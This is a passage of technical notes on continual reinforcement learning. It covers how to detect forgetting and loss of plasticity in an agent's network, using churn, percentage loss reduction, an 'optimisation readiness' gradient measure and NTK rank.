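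- *The agent learns the new task but its return on the old one drops.* This is forgetting. Churn on a reference set from the old task shows when the predictions moved, but only new episodes of that task show whether the agent can still do it.

The copies' starting losses may be very different from the new network's, so it helps to compare the percentage by which each loss falls as well as the final losses. Wang and colleagues use this percentage as their measure of plasticity.

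They also offer a cheaper check, optimisation readiness, which needs data from the new task but no further training:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{L}\times\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat g\rVert^2}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $g$ is its gradient over all the data, and $\hat g$ is the gradient from one mini-batch. The first factor measures how strong the gradient is relative to the remaining loss, and the second measures how consistent the gradient is between batches. In a slowly changing regression task, this number predicted which of two saved networks would learn more in about 98% of pairs, compared with about 77% for NTK rank. Wang and colleagues tested it only on supervised learning, so using it for a critic requires holding the targets fixed and checking it against the side experiment.

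NTK rank is still useful as an early warning because it requires no labels. Luo and colleagues measured it on a fixed set of states from a task outside the training sequence, so it can be compared across tasks. A fall in rank is a good reason to run the side experiment, but it doesn't justify resetting the critic on its own.
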